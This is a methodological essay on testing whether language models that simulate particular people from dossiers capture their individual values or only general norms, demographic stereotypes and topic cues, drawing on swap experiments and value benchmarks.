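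Later research on first impressions uses a simpler division between *normative accuracy*, which is knowing what people in general are like, and *distinctive accuracy*, which is knowing how a particular person differs from them. The invented answers below, given on a 1 to 7 scale of agreement, show how well a model can score with normative accuracy alone.

| Statement | People in general | Ana | Ben | Model, for either |
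|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors should tell patients the truth | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Palliative care needs more money | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Hospitals may sell patients' records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A doctor may help a dying patient to die | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The model predicted the average person's answers for both Ana and Ben, so its swap contrast is zero, and it is 3 points wrong about each of them on the one statement that sharply divides them. Yet across the four statements, its answers correlate 0.87 with Ana's and 0.85 with Ben's, which a report could present as evidence that it predicted both people well. To measure distinctive accuracy, the tester first subtracts the average person's answer from every entry. That leaves 0, 1, 0, 3 for Ana; 1, 0, 0, −3 for Ben; and four zeros for the model.

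When a correlation is computed across questions for one person, an AI's score rises if it knows which statements nearly everyone accepts. Computing it across people for one question removes this advantage. Peng and colleagues correlate across people, and they note that an earlier study of simulated interviewees, which correlated across questions, reported a much higher figure.

An extrapolation can also reflect what is typical of people like this person, rather than of people in general or of this person in particular. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes and values of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers with the participants' present attitudes. Answers from the two models tested correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone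 with that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual participant's answer. A swap between two people with very different profiles could therefore produce a sizeable contrast even if the model knew only what is typical of each profile.

There can also be a trade-off between normative and distinctive accuracy. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* tests a theory that predicts that when people try to judge someone accurately, their judgments will match that person's unique traits more closely and the average person's traits less closely. If models behave similarly, telling a model to attend closely to the individual could improve distinctive accuracy, which is what the tester cares about, and still lower the overall score.

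Cronbach's algebra explains why that can happen. For a judge whose predictions correlate *r* with the truth, squared error is lowest when the predictions spread *r* times as widely as the people do. If *r* is 0.4, the best spread is 40 per cent of the real one, and a judge who exceeds 80 per cent does worse than one who predicts the average answer for everybody. A tester who looks only at error will sometimes prefer a model that ignores the dossiers to one that has learned something from them. The swap contrast doesn't have this flaw, since it is zero for any model that gives everyone the same answer. The algebra also shows that a narrow spread isn't always a mistake. If the goal is to minimize error and the evidence about Ana is weak, a model should predict an answer near the average for her, although a group of people simulated this way will look too much alike.

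### Variation between people and variation between runs

Answers can differ because the dossiers differ or because the model varies from run to run, and a tester who takes one answer per dossier can't tell which. Write the answer from dossier *j* on run *t* as

*m*ⱼₜ = *μ* + *a*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼₜ

where *μ* is the model's overall average, *a*ⱼ is what dossier *j* adds to it, and *ε*ⱼₜ is the accident of the run. The variance of single answers is then the variance of *a* plus the variance of *ε*. Averaging *R* runs divides the *ε* part by *R*, and subtracting what remains of it from the variance of the averages gives an estimate of how far the dossiers themselves separate people.

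*Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) at first estimated the noise in a simulated population by comparing different simulated people, which combined the model's randomness with differences between those people. Running the same message 20 times on each of three fixed simulated people isolated the randomness and showed that the model was about twice as precise as the first estimate had implied.

The main control over run-to-run variation is *temperature*, a setting that determines how often the model picks something other than its most probable next word. Raising it can spread out simulated people who are too similar, but the variation it adds is random and unrelated to the person being simulated. In the three-person example, the model's answers have a variance of 1 and the people's have a variance of 4, so adding random variation with a variance of 3 would match the human spread (ignoring the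 ends of the scale). The covariance with the reference answers would stay at 2 on average, so the correlation would fall from 1 to about 0.5. The mean squared error would rise from 1.7 to 4.7 with people's own dossiers and by the same 3 points with other people's, so the squared-error contrast wouldn't change.

The published results, which all concern people's present views, mostly fit this. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), all three chatbots gave more varied answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0, though people's answers still varied much more. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated runs added variation equal to only 12 per cent of the human variation that the profiles left unexplained. Peng and colleagues got their best overall results at a temperature of 0, where the average correlation with the matched people was 0.23, compared with 0.20 at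 their standard setting of 0.7.

The evidence on group averages is less clear. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that lower temperatures worsened the fit to countries' survey answers with every prompting method, and that temperature changes the expected answer as well as the spread. For example, if a model nearly always answers 7 on a scale that ends at 7, extra randomness can only lower its average. A higher temperature may therefore correct a bias in the group without revealing anything about any individual. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) scores the group and individual levels separately, by checking whether simulated answers reproduce the relations between questionnaires across a panel of 2,058 people and whether each simulated answer corresponds to the answer of the real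 person being simulated.

### The baselines

A score means little unless the tester knows what a model would score with less information. Peng and colleagues' simulated people, based on full dossiers, had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Uniformly random answers scored 0.629, and the model scored 0.734 with no information about anyone and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The last score was not significantly different from the score with full dossiers. A swap test needs four such comparisons.

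| Baseline | What the model receives | What a better score with the person's own dossier suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No dossier | the question and instructions alone | the dossier improves on the model default |
| Demographics only | facts such as age, sex, religion and party | the model uses more than group membership |
| Random other person | a dossier drawn from the rest of the group | the answer depends on having a dossier that fits |
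| Similar other person | the dossier of someone close in topic, background or style | the model uses something closer to the individual |

The no-dossier prompt should say that nothing is known about the person and ask for the best guess, because a model that expects an interview may answer oddly if that space is left empty. Romanova and colleagues faced this problem with a model trained to use a history. They tested it with the history hidden, and also trained a separate model that never had one, which proved the stronger baseline. Showing participants different versions of a question can also distort the baseline. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 even without a dossier, because the model responded to the version of the question each participant had seen.

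The no-dossier score also reveals what a swap contrast consists of. A random person's dossier can push the model away from an answer that it would otherwise have got roughly right, so the contrast adds the help from the right dossier to the harm from the wrong one:

*C* = (error with no dossier − error with own dossier) + (error with another's dossier − error with no dossier).

If the model in the three-person example answers 4 without a dossier, its mean error is 1.33. The right dossier reduces this error by 0.33 and a wrong one increases it by 0.67, so two-thirds of the 1.0 contrast is harm from the wrong dossier. Harm was also the larger part of the contrast in Romanova and colleagues' news experiment. A user who will only supply the right dossier should care mainly about the first bracket, which is the reduction in error from the right dossier.

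The similar other person is the most demanding of the four and the hardest to choose. A random replacement for Ana's dossier might be an interview about farm subsidies, and a model could do badly with it just because it contains nothing about dying. Romanova and colleagues convert each history into a list of numbers representing its content, then choose the derangement that makes the swapped pairs as similar as possible overall. For Ana, the tester might look for another woman who nursed a parent through a long illness and wrote to a newspaper about it. But if that woman also believes the law denied her parent a right, the two reference answers will be nearly the same, and a small contrast will be the correct result. The tester should match the replacement to Ana on subject, experience and writing style, and ignore her views on assisted dying when matching.

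## Experiments that give the model the wrong person's history

When a tester replaces Ana's dossier with a stranger's, the topics usually change along with the values, and either change could make the model worse at predicting her answers. Researchers who build personalized systems have repeatedly run into this problem, and most of the evidence in this section comes from their experiments. They deal with news articles, films and online arguments, and none tests what anyone would conclude after reflection.

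Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the two changes in 2024. According to Romanova and colleagues, Wu's team used LaMP, a set of tasks for testing personalization, and gave the model items that were relevant to a user's query but came from other users' records. These items helped on two tasks and hurt on four. Material on the right subject can therefore help even when it comes from the wrong person, but not reliably.

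### Sorting the news

Romanova and colleagues went further by testing wrong histories that increasingly resembled the right one. In their main task, the model assigned a news article to one of 15 categories using six of the user's earlier articles. The test set had 1,605 articles from 323 users. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged. A trained add-on compressed each history into eight lists of numbers and fed these to the model. They trained the add-on three times and averaged the results. In the first six rows below, only the history changes.

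| History | Accuracy (%) | Points below own history | What the condition preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 | – | everything |
| Composite matched on text and category | 78.4 | 0.9 | similar text and the same six categories |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2 | 1.2 | similar text |
| Similar user's | 75.8 | 3.6 | somewhat similar text, from one real person |
| Random user's | 69.2 | 10.1 | only the form of a history |
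| Hidden during the test | 74.5 | 4.8 | no history, in a system trained to use one |
| None, in a separately trained system | 77.1 | 2.3 | no history, in a system trained without one |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The random swap changed both the person and the subjects, and lowered the score by 10.1 points. A similar user's history still came from the wrong person but changed the subjects less, and the drop was 3.6 points. Romanova and colleagues also assembled composite histories from other users' articles, which matched the original more closely than any real user's history did. In the last type of composite, each article also had to match the category of the one it replaced. Each of these histories drew on 5.8 different people on average, so it didn't describe any real person, but the score fell by only 0.9 points. The true drop may be zero, since one way of calculating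 the uncertainty gives a range from 0.1 to 1.8 points and another from −0.3 to 2.1.

One comparison in the study makes subject matter look especially important. Romanova and colleagues built another composite that was only as similar to the original history as the similar user's history was. It scored 75.8 per cent, the same as the similar user's history. At that level of similarity, six articles by one real person helped the system no more than six articles by several people.

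They then removed the articles and gave the system only six category names, like a newspaper's section headings. Accuracy was 76.7 per cent with the names from the user's own history and 68.0 per cent with those from a random user's. That gap of 8.7 points is 86 per cent of the gap produced by full histories. Yet with the user's own category names, the system was 0.4 points less accurate than the one trained without any history. Swapping histories can thus produce a large difference in accuracy even when the user's own information is no better than having no history.

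When an article's correct category appeared in the user's own history but not in the similar user's, the user's own history was 9.6 points better. When the category appeared in both, the advantage was 3.0 points. When it appeared only in the similar user's history, that history was 4.6 points better. The model had apparently learned to expect more of whatever the history contained. But it did more than pick the most common category, because a simple vote among the six categories was right only 43.6 per cent of the time.

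The last two rows of the table instead show how much the user's own history helps. Hiding it lowers performance by 4.8 points, but using it improves performance by only 2.3 points over the separately trained system, which is the stronger no-history baseline. A random history lowers performance to 7.9 points below that same baseline. So more than three-quarters of the 10.1-point contrast is damage done by the wrong history.

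These percentages don't measure how much of the effect depends on the person. A similar user may share the user's preferences as well as the user's subjects, and if so, the 3.6-point gap understates how much depends on the individual. The composites have the opposite weakness, because they also lack the coherence of one person's history, which may account for some of the remaining 0.9 points.

Ana's dossier would normally go into the prompt as text, not be compressed into eight lists of numbers. Romanova and colleagues therefore also gave the same model the histories as ordinary text, without any training. Accuracy was 66.2 per cent with the user's own history, 63.9 with a similar user's, 60.7 with no history and 58.3 with a random user's. The order is the same as before, so the compression didn't produce that order.

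### People the system had not seen before

The full training data included earlier articles for all 323 users in the news experiment. A system could therefore have learned which categories each user tends to need and used the history mainly to recognize the user. To check this, Romanova and colleagues divided the users into two groups, trained new systems on each group, and tested them on both.

| Points below own history | Users seen in training | New users |
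|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Composite matched on text and category | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| History hidden during the test | 3.7 | 0.8 |

For new users, the estimated advantage of using their own history over a similar user's is 0.65, with an uncertainty range of −1.1 to 2.2. That range includes both no advantage and one large enough to matter. The random swap still lowers the score by 7.9 points. A tester who ran only the random swap would report a strong effect for these users, even though the system may know nothing about them beyond their usual subjects.

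In another experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained a system with each user's history permanently replaced by a similar user's. Its accuracy was 78.9 per cent, almost as high as the 79.4 per cent of the system trained on the right histories. When they then gave it the users' real histories, accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent. The system may have learned to use each borrowed history to identify the user, or it may have learned what usually goes with that kind of history. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

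In tests of values, the risk is greatest with public figures, so private individuals make better test subjects. If Ana were a well-known columnist, a model might recognize her from two letters and answer from what it had read about her elsewhere. Replacing the letters would then change the answer a great deal, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had worked out her views from the dossier.

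The news result may also be unusual. On four other LaMP tasks (choosing citations, predicting product ratings, and writing headlines and scholarly titles), Romanova and colleagues found too little difference between results with the user's own history and with a random one to break that difference into components. In a small trial with film tags and new users, accuracy was about the same with the user's own history (50.0 per cent), a similar user's (50.1) and a random user's (49.6), but lower with the history hidden (45.1). That trial used a single training run and had no system trained without histories for comparison.

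### Which replies changed people's minds

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) uses a task that is closer to moral judgment than predicting news categories. Its data come from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a delta. The model has to pick the reply that earned the delta from a set of ten. A delta records a change of mind after hearing an argument, so it has some connection with reflection, but it doesn't show what the poster would conclude after hearing every side.

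The dataset contains 133 test questions from 41 authors, with about 7,500 of their earlier conversations as history. For each author, Zhang and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights on their own history and had the model write a summary of the author. With both, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama ranked the persuasive reply among its top three 45.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36.8 per cent for the ordinary model and 30 per cent for guessing.

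The researchers then ran a swap test on two models. For each question, they replaced the author's extra weights and summary with those of the most similar author, a fairly similar one, one in the middle or a dissimilar one. They judged similarity by comparing the text of the authors' posts. Every replacement lowered performance, and the drop was larger the more similar the replacement author was. This is the reverse of the order in the news experiment.

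Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar author's profile misleads the model because two people can write about the same things and still find different arguments convincing. The model confidently applies the similar author's taste and gets the answer wrong. They suggest that a very different author's profile has little to do with the question, so the model relies on its general knowledge.

Part of this fits the difference between the two tasks. In the news experiment, a similar user's history contained the right category almost as often as the user's own did (for 797 of the 1,605 articles, against 850). On ChangeMyView, all ten replies are about the same post, so a history on the same subject doesn't show which reply persuaded the author. That would explain why similarity doesn't help there, but not why it makes things worse. Explaining that requires the further claim that the model relies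 more on a similar profile than on a dissimilar one.

That claim has problems. The extra weights are fully active whoever they belong to, so nothing guarantees that a dissimilar author's weights will have little influence. Zhang and colleagues also report that the trends stayed much the same when they included the replies that had persuaded each author in the measure of similarity. If the trouble were that similar posters have different tastes in arguments, including evidence of those tastes should have reduced it. (It might not have if the measure still mostly detected subject matter.)

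Comparing the model's choices with and without a profile would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, a similar profile should change the model's choices a lot, and a dissimilar profile should change them less. The published scores can't show this because they measure only how highly the model ranked the right reply, and a score can fall equally whether the model follows the wrong person's taste or chooses erratically.

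Chance could also explain the result. With 133 questions, a score near 45 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparisons on the same questions are more precise, but repeating each run ten times doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The procedure also allowed one author to be the nearest match for many others. If that author's weights were poor, the "most similar" condition would score badly for a reason unrelated to similarity. Romanova and colleagues avoided this by using each user's history exactly once.

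Some of the 9-point improvement over the ordinary model doesn't depend on having the right person's history, since the trained model beat the ordinary one even with a dissimilar author's profile. Zhang and colleagues credit this to the way they trained it to reason. The extra weights also taught the model the task as well as the author's preferences, and the ordinary model had no such training. The choice of questions matters too. Zhang and colleagues started with 327 and kept the 133 that two small models usually got wrong without any history, so almost any change to the model might improve its score. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement doesn't depend on the person by training a model on many authors' histories and then testing it without a profile.

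The swap is evidence against the idea that the model simply picks the reply most people would like, because such a model would choose the same reply whoever's profile it had. The claim that similar people's profiles do the most harm is much less certain. The models tested also had at most 14 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

### The same situation, another person's response

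A history usually contains both situations and responses, such as a film and the tag someone gave it, or a product and its rating. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced a user's records with other people's records of closely similar situations. They matched the records on the task, the content of the situation, its relevance to the current question, length and, where available, date, but not on the response. For an interview about assisted dying, this would mean keeping the interviewer's questions and using another person's answers.

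Their tests covered six LaMP tasks, including film tags, product ratings, headlines and paraphrased tweets, so they concern habits and style rather than moral views, whether those the user holds now or those they would hold on reflection. Two measures appear below. The quality index combines the scores on all six tasks, scaled so that the user's own records score 100. The likelihood gain is how much the records raise the log probability of each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) in the correct output, compared with having no records.

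| Records in the prompt | Quality index | Likelihood gain per token |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Other users', matched on situation | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| Random other users' | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

A gain of 0.041 makes each token of the correct output about 4 per cent more probable on average, and a gain of 0.024 about 2.4 per cent. Other people's records of similar situations therefore provided nearly 60 per cent of the benefit, perhaps by showing the model what a good headline or rating looks like. The remaining 40 per cent or so depended on having this user's responses.

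As in the news experiment, the closest replacement did the least harm here. But even another user's whole profile helped slightly on the likelihood measure, whereas a random history in the news experiment was worse than none. The harm from a wrong history seems to vary a good deal with the task and the system.

Two features of the design affect the estimate in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues trained their system for choosing records partly to prefer those that help more than their matched replacements do, so the chosen records should look more personal than ordinary ones. But they could find enough matches for only 87.5 per cent of the records and left out the rest, which may be the kind that set a person apart. Liu and colleagues say that their comparison measures the effect of replacing records in a particular model, and doesn't identify a causal effect of the user's identity.

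### When the change is too small to measure

To learn which part of a dossier matters, a tester might change one detail and keep the rest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, did this with synthetic profiles, either replacing one field or adding one sentence about a trait. They measured how far the change shifted a model's preference between two answers. The profiles did not describe real people, so this part of their work tests the model's sensitivity to such changes but cannot test its correctness.

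In models that had not yet been trained as assistants, a trait inside a full profile had only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had alone. Similarly, in the news experiment, replacing one or two of the six articles in a history changed accuracy by at most about half a point, even when the new articles came from a random user, but replacing all six lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. So if a tester changes one paragraph of Ana's dossier and the answer doesn't change, the model may still be using the dossier as a whole.

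Effects this small can be no larger than rounding error. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and many systems use a 16-bit format to save memory. Zhou and colleagues repeated their profile tests on Qwen2.5 in a more precise 32-bit format. In the version without assistant training, the typical effect of a changed trait was 0.064 on the log-odds scale, which would move an evenly balanced choice from 50 to 51.6 per cent. The typical difference between the two formats was larger, at 0.079. Three of five statistical comparisons that used replaced fields had been significant in the 16-bit format, but none remained significant in the 32-bit format.

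Grouping the prompts differently for processing could also change an answer. In two newer Qwen models, it shifted some log odds by as much as 1.0, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 73 per cent. Testers can capture this noise in their repeated runs by submitting the unchanged dossier in different groups of prompts.

A stronger response to a persona can be less accurate. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues compared different versions of the same models with the current opinions of groups in US surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the version that reacted more strongly to personas fitted the surveys worse. Adjusting how confident the models were removed most of that disadvantage, but could not correct cases in which a model reversed the difference between two groups. The assistant-trained models got the direction of a difference between groups right 57 to 70 per cent of the time,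 whereas two halves of the survey's respondents agreed on the direction 95 per cent of the time.

### Swapping dossiers about values

The subject of a dossier could affect a moral answer much as it affected the news categories. If most people in a model's training text who write at length about a dying parent and the law want the law changed, the model could predict Ana's support for assisted dying from her dossier's subject, without using her argument. Replacing the dossier with an interview about fishing quotas would then make the prediction worse, which would look like evidence that the model had used her argument.

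A fourth fictional person, Dina, helps to separate these possibilities. She nursed her mother through motor neurone disease and also wrote to a newspaper about it. She believes the law protected her mother from making a choice out of despair. We can compare two imaginary models, supposing that Ana's reference answer is 7 on a scale of support from 1 to 7.

| Dossier used to predict Ana's answer | Model that follows values | Model that follows subjects |
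|---|---|---|
| Ana's own | 7 (error 0) | 6 (error 1) |
| Interview about fishing quotas | 4 (error 3) | 4 (error 3) |
| Dina's | 1 (error 6) | 6 (error 1) |

The fishing interview lowers the first model's score by 3 points and the second's by 2, so a random swap hardly distinguishes them. Dina's dossier does distinguish them, because it lowers the first model's score by 6 points and doesn't change the second's.

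In this example, the more similar dossier does the most harm to the model that understands Ana, which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues reported. If the tester had chosen a similar person who agreed with Ana, the harm would have been close to zero. The two orderings in the experiments are therefore compatible in principle, and which one a tester should expect depends on whether "similar" includes similar views. If testers report only that the replacement was similar, readers can't tell which ordering to expect.

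The tester can also adapt other controls from the news experiment. One is to give the model only a list of the subjects in Ana's dossier, such as motor neurone disease, newspaper letters and assisted dying, and do the same for Ben. If the answers from the two lists differ as much as the answers from the full dossiers, the model may be responding mainly to subject matter. Another is to give the model a composite of passages from many people who write about Ana's subjects but hold mixed opinions.

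It is simpler to prevent the problem by asking everyone the same interview questions. Every dossier then covers roughly the same subjects, and a swap mostly changes what people said about them. Survey answers already have this advantage, but letters and social media posts don't, because the people who wrote them chose their own subjects.

The subjects a person chooses to write about can themselves be evidence of their values. Ben keeps returning to residents who apologise for being a burden, and someone who never mentioned them would probably be a different sort of person. Requiring every dossier to cover the same subjects removes the confusion between subjects and views, but also removes some of what makes Ben recognizable. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of swap, one with the same subjects in every dossier and one with subjects people chose themselves. A model that does well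 only on the second kind may be learning something real about people, but the tester can't yet say that it has understood their views.

Even without reference answers collected after reflection, a useful first step is to ask the model what the person in each dossier thinks now and what that person would think after a year of study. The tester can score the first answer against the person's real one. Suppose the model tells Ana and Dina apart on the first question but gives the same answer for both on the second. Then it detected the difference between their dossiers, but that difference disappeared from its answers when it was asked to imagine reflection. The matching answers could be a correct prediction that the two would converge, or they could be substitution.

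## Experiments with contrasting people: does the answer follow values or surface cues?

Comparing Ana with Dina is a sharper test than comparing Ana with a stranger, because Ana's and Dina's dossiers have the same subject but opposite conclusions about the law. A tester can look for such a pair among real people, write one, or edit an existing dossier to create one.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) takes the first route with groups. It picks pairs of demographic subgroups that disagree strongly in human data on political, moral and visual tasks, then checks whether a model's simulations distinguish them. For individuals, the tester would search a survey panel for two people with similar lives and opposed answers. The tester could score the model against their present views, but the two people would also differ in many ways the tester didn't choose. A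 writer can invent characters who differ only in chosen ways, but the reference answer is then just the writer's opinion of what such a person would say.

Editing changes one element of a real dossier and keeps most of the rest. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) removed demographic facts, personality traits or both from real participants' profiles, but kept their initial beliefs and their familiarity with the topic. This had no consistent effect on how well the models matched the beliefs people reported after an update. Those reported beliefs are still far from a reflective view. Demographic and personality labels may matter little once a profile states what someone believes. Such edits may also be too small to affect the output, as in Zhou and colleagues' long profiles.

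### Predictions made in advance

Whichever route the tester takes, the expected result should be on paper before the model runs. Ana's and Ben's life stories can each support several verdicts, so almost any difference between their answers will look sensible afterwards. For Ana and Ben, the list might look like this:

| Proposal | Expected support |
|---|---|
| A doctor may help a dying patient to die | Ana higher |
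| A hospital needs an outside opinion before it ends a disabled patient's treatment | Ben higher |
| Palliative care should get more money | both high |
| Hospitals may sell patients' records | both low |

The second row detects a model that simply gives Ana higher numbers. The last two detect a model that exaggerates every difference because the dossiers look so different. A prediction about reflective views assumes that the disagreement would remain after reflection, and the tester should write that assumption down too.

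### A label and a reason

Most contrasting pairs differ in both values and social labels. If a tester compares a religious man who believes life is sacred with a secular woman who believes people should control their own deaths, the model can get the direction of the difference right from the word "religious" alone. To find out whether the model used the values or the labels, the tester also needs two less typical people, a religious man who believes people should control their own deaths and a secular woman who believes life is sacred.

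Suppose a tester writes four short profiles, two of religious people and two of secular people. In each pair, one person reasons from the sanctity of life and the other from autonomy. The model predicts each person's support for assisted dying on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the average answer from real people of each kind, using invented figures.

| Profile | Model's answer | Real people |
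|---|---|---|
| Religious, sanctity of life | 2 | 2 |
| Religious, autonomy | 3 | 5 |
| Secular, sanctity of life | 5 | 3 |
| Secular, autonomy | 6 | 6 |

The effect of the label is the average difference between secular and religious profiles that give the same reasons:

[(5 − 2) + (6 − 3)] / 2 = 3.

The effect of the reasons is the average difference between profiles with the same label:

[(3 − 2) + (6 − 5)] / 2 = 1.

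The model's answers differ between profiles, but they follow the stereotype. It predicts more support from a secular person who thinks life is sacred than from a religious person who thinks the choice belongs to the patient. Among the real people in the example, the label changes support by 1 and the reasons change it by 3, while in the model's predictions these effects are reversed. A tester who ran only the first and last profiles would have found that the predictions matched the real answers perfectly.

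A label effect above zero can be correct, because religion is evidence about a person's other beliefs. Even in the invented human data, it moves support by a point. The mistake is giving it three times the weight it has among people. Suchecki and Florès describe this kind of comparison in the psychologist Egon Brunswik's terms. A cue's *validity* is how strongly it relates to what people think, and its *utilisation* is how much weight the judge gives it. Without human data, a tester can measure only utilisation.

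*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports that in earlier work by Andy Liu, Mona Diab and Daniel Fried, models asked to write as a person with a given position sometimes replaced that position with an attitude stereotypical of the person's group.

The tester should write several versions of each profile, since one vivid sentence about autonomy could outweigh a dull one about sanctity. It also helps to ask about each of the four profiles twice, first for the person's present view and then for their view after a year of study. If the label matters more the second time, the model is relying on the stereotype where the profile gives too little information. That would be a bad sign on most theories of idealized values, because reflection is supposed to work on a person's reasons.

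### When the model has to infer the value

The four profiles explicitly state each person's reasons. Real dossiers often contain only what someone chose, so a model has to infer the person's values from the pattern of choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models identify the value behind such a pattern or rely on a surface feature that accompanies it. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and all these doctors happen to practise family medicine. A poor assistant would recommend only family doctors, rather than any doctor who explains things well.

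The benchmark creates such coincidences between values and surface features on purpose. In one test, an invented user chooses repeatedly between two AI legal assistants. The user always picks the one that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over the one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The value (avoiding harm) and the surface feature (frequent updates) therefore predict the user's choices equally well. The test then separates the two with a new pair of assistants, one that avoids harm but gives few updates and one that corrects past errors and gives frequent updates. The model has to predict which one the user would choose.

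Ashkinaze and colleagues used 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and keeping faith, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. They chose 20 pairs of opposite surface features with the help of crowdworkers, who rated how shallow and how neutral each pair was. They combined these values and features with eight settings, such as healthcare and finance, to make 12,000 test questions, which they gave to nine models.

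The deep value generalization rate is the share of test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's preferred value. A model that always follows the value scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores 0. A model that guesses at random or follows each cue equally often would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.30, which means they followed the surface feature 70 per cent of the time, more often than guessing would produce.

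| Model | Standard prompt | Reasoning before answering | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
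| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Every model scored significantly below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, and showing a model 40 past choices instead of a handful made almost no difference. The user's preferred value mattered more, with a rate of 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism.

A model that scores below 0.5 may not have made a mistake, because the value and the surface cue both fit the user's past choices perfectly. Someone who likes frequent updates may care about them more than about the assistant's ethics. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the choice matching the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that a perfect overlap between value and cue is a worst case. Their checks with human participants didn't include the main task, so nobody knows what people would score on it.

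The last column of the table gives results for a prompt that removed the ambiguity with an explicit instruction to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences. The average still rose only to 0.33. When told which value a user preferred, the models picked the matching option 95 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people. Their main difficulty therefore seems to be working out the value from the user's choices.

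Asking for a short rationale before the answer lowered the average to 0.25, and the rationales often mentioned the surface features. This is another reason not to treat a fluent explanation of Ana's verdict as evidence that her values produced it.

The users are invented and choose between software assistants, so the benchmark does not measure real people's present or reflective views. The models also date from spring 2025 or earlier. But the same design can be used with dossiers. If Ana writes in formal prose and Ben speaks plainly, a tester can rewrite her letters in his style and his interview in hers, keeping every argument. A model that follows values should give the same answer for each person as before.

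### Characters without labels

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) instead removes social labels. The person is always "Character A", so the model can't rely on sex, ethnicity or religion. The dataset contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, such as a doctor's choice between kidney patients when one is a close friend. Each dilemma has 11 descriptions of Character A's values, 3,795 in all, which GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. The model must say whether Character A would find a certain action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous.

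Most of the 14 models did well when given a character who sees both sides but puts one value first. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were each right 95 per cent of the time. Strong models can therefore usually follow someone's priorities when the description states them and offers no stereotype as a shortcut. Across the whole task, two people who answered a sample of 50 dilemmas got 92.8 per cent right, and the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, got 88.9 per cent.

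The models did much worse with characters torn between two values, and with some whose values had come under pressure. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the averages come from Lee and colleagues' scores for each model.

| Character and question | Correct answer | All 14 models | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always torn | ambiguous | 42.9 | 24.1 | 51.0 |
| Once firm, now torn: earlier view | yes or no | 91.6 | 97.5 | 98.6 |
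| Once firm, now torn: current view | ambiguous | 48.7 | 59.9 | 51.3 |
| Challenged but still firm: earlier view | yes or no | 86.5 | 81.5 | 92.2 |
| Challenged but still firm: current view | the same | 65.3 | 77.4 | 87.0 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize the drop between the second and third rows, which averages 42.95 points, and conclude that models struggle to reason about changed values. They also found that the reasoning behind wrong answers often relied too heavily on the character's earlier view. But the correct answer in the third row is "ambiguous", and models gave that answer less than half the time on average even for characters who had always been torn (first row). The models did slightly better with characters who had become torn. Most of the drop may therefore reflect a general tendency to avoid the answer "ambiguous".

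The last two rows avoid this problem because the character's answer stays the same. Accuracy still fell by 21 points on average. Sticking to the earlier view can't explain these errors, since that view was still correct. The models must have changed their answer for a steadfast character, to the opposite one or to "ambiguous", after reading that the character had faced a challenge. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 89 to 32 per cent. The drop was only 4 to 5 points for GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek 3.1, so newer models may have largely overcome this error.

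A prompt for an extrapolated judgment always contains a challenge of this sort. If a tester says that Ben spent a year reading people who disagree with him, some models may describe a more moderate Ben for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues' task is also easier than extrapolation in one respect, because the description reports how the character responded, while a model extrapolating Ben's reflective view has to predict his response. The answer key is based on what a written description implies, not on any real person's present or reflective views.

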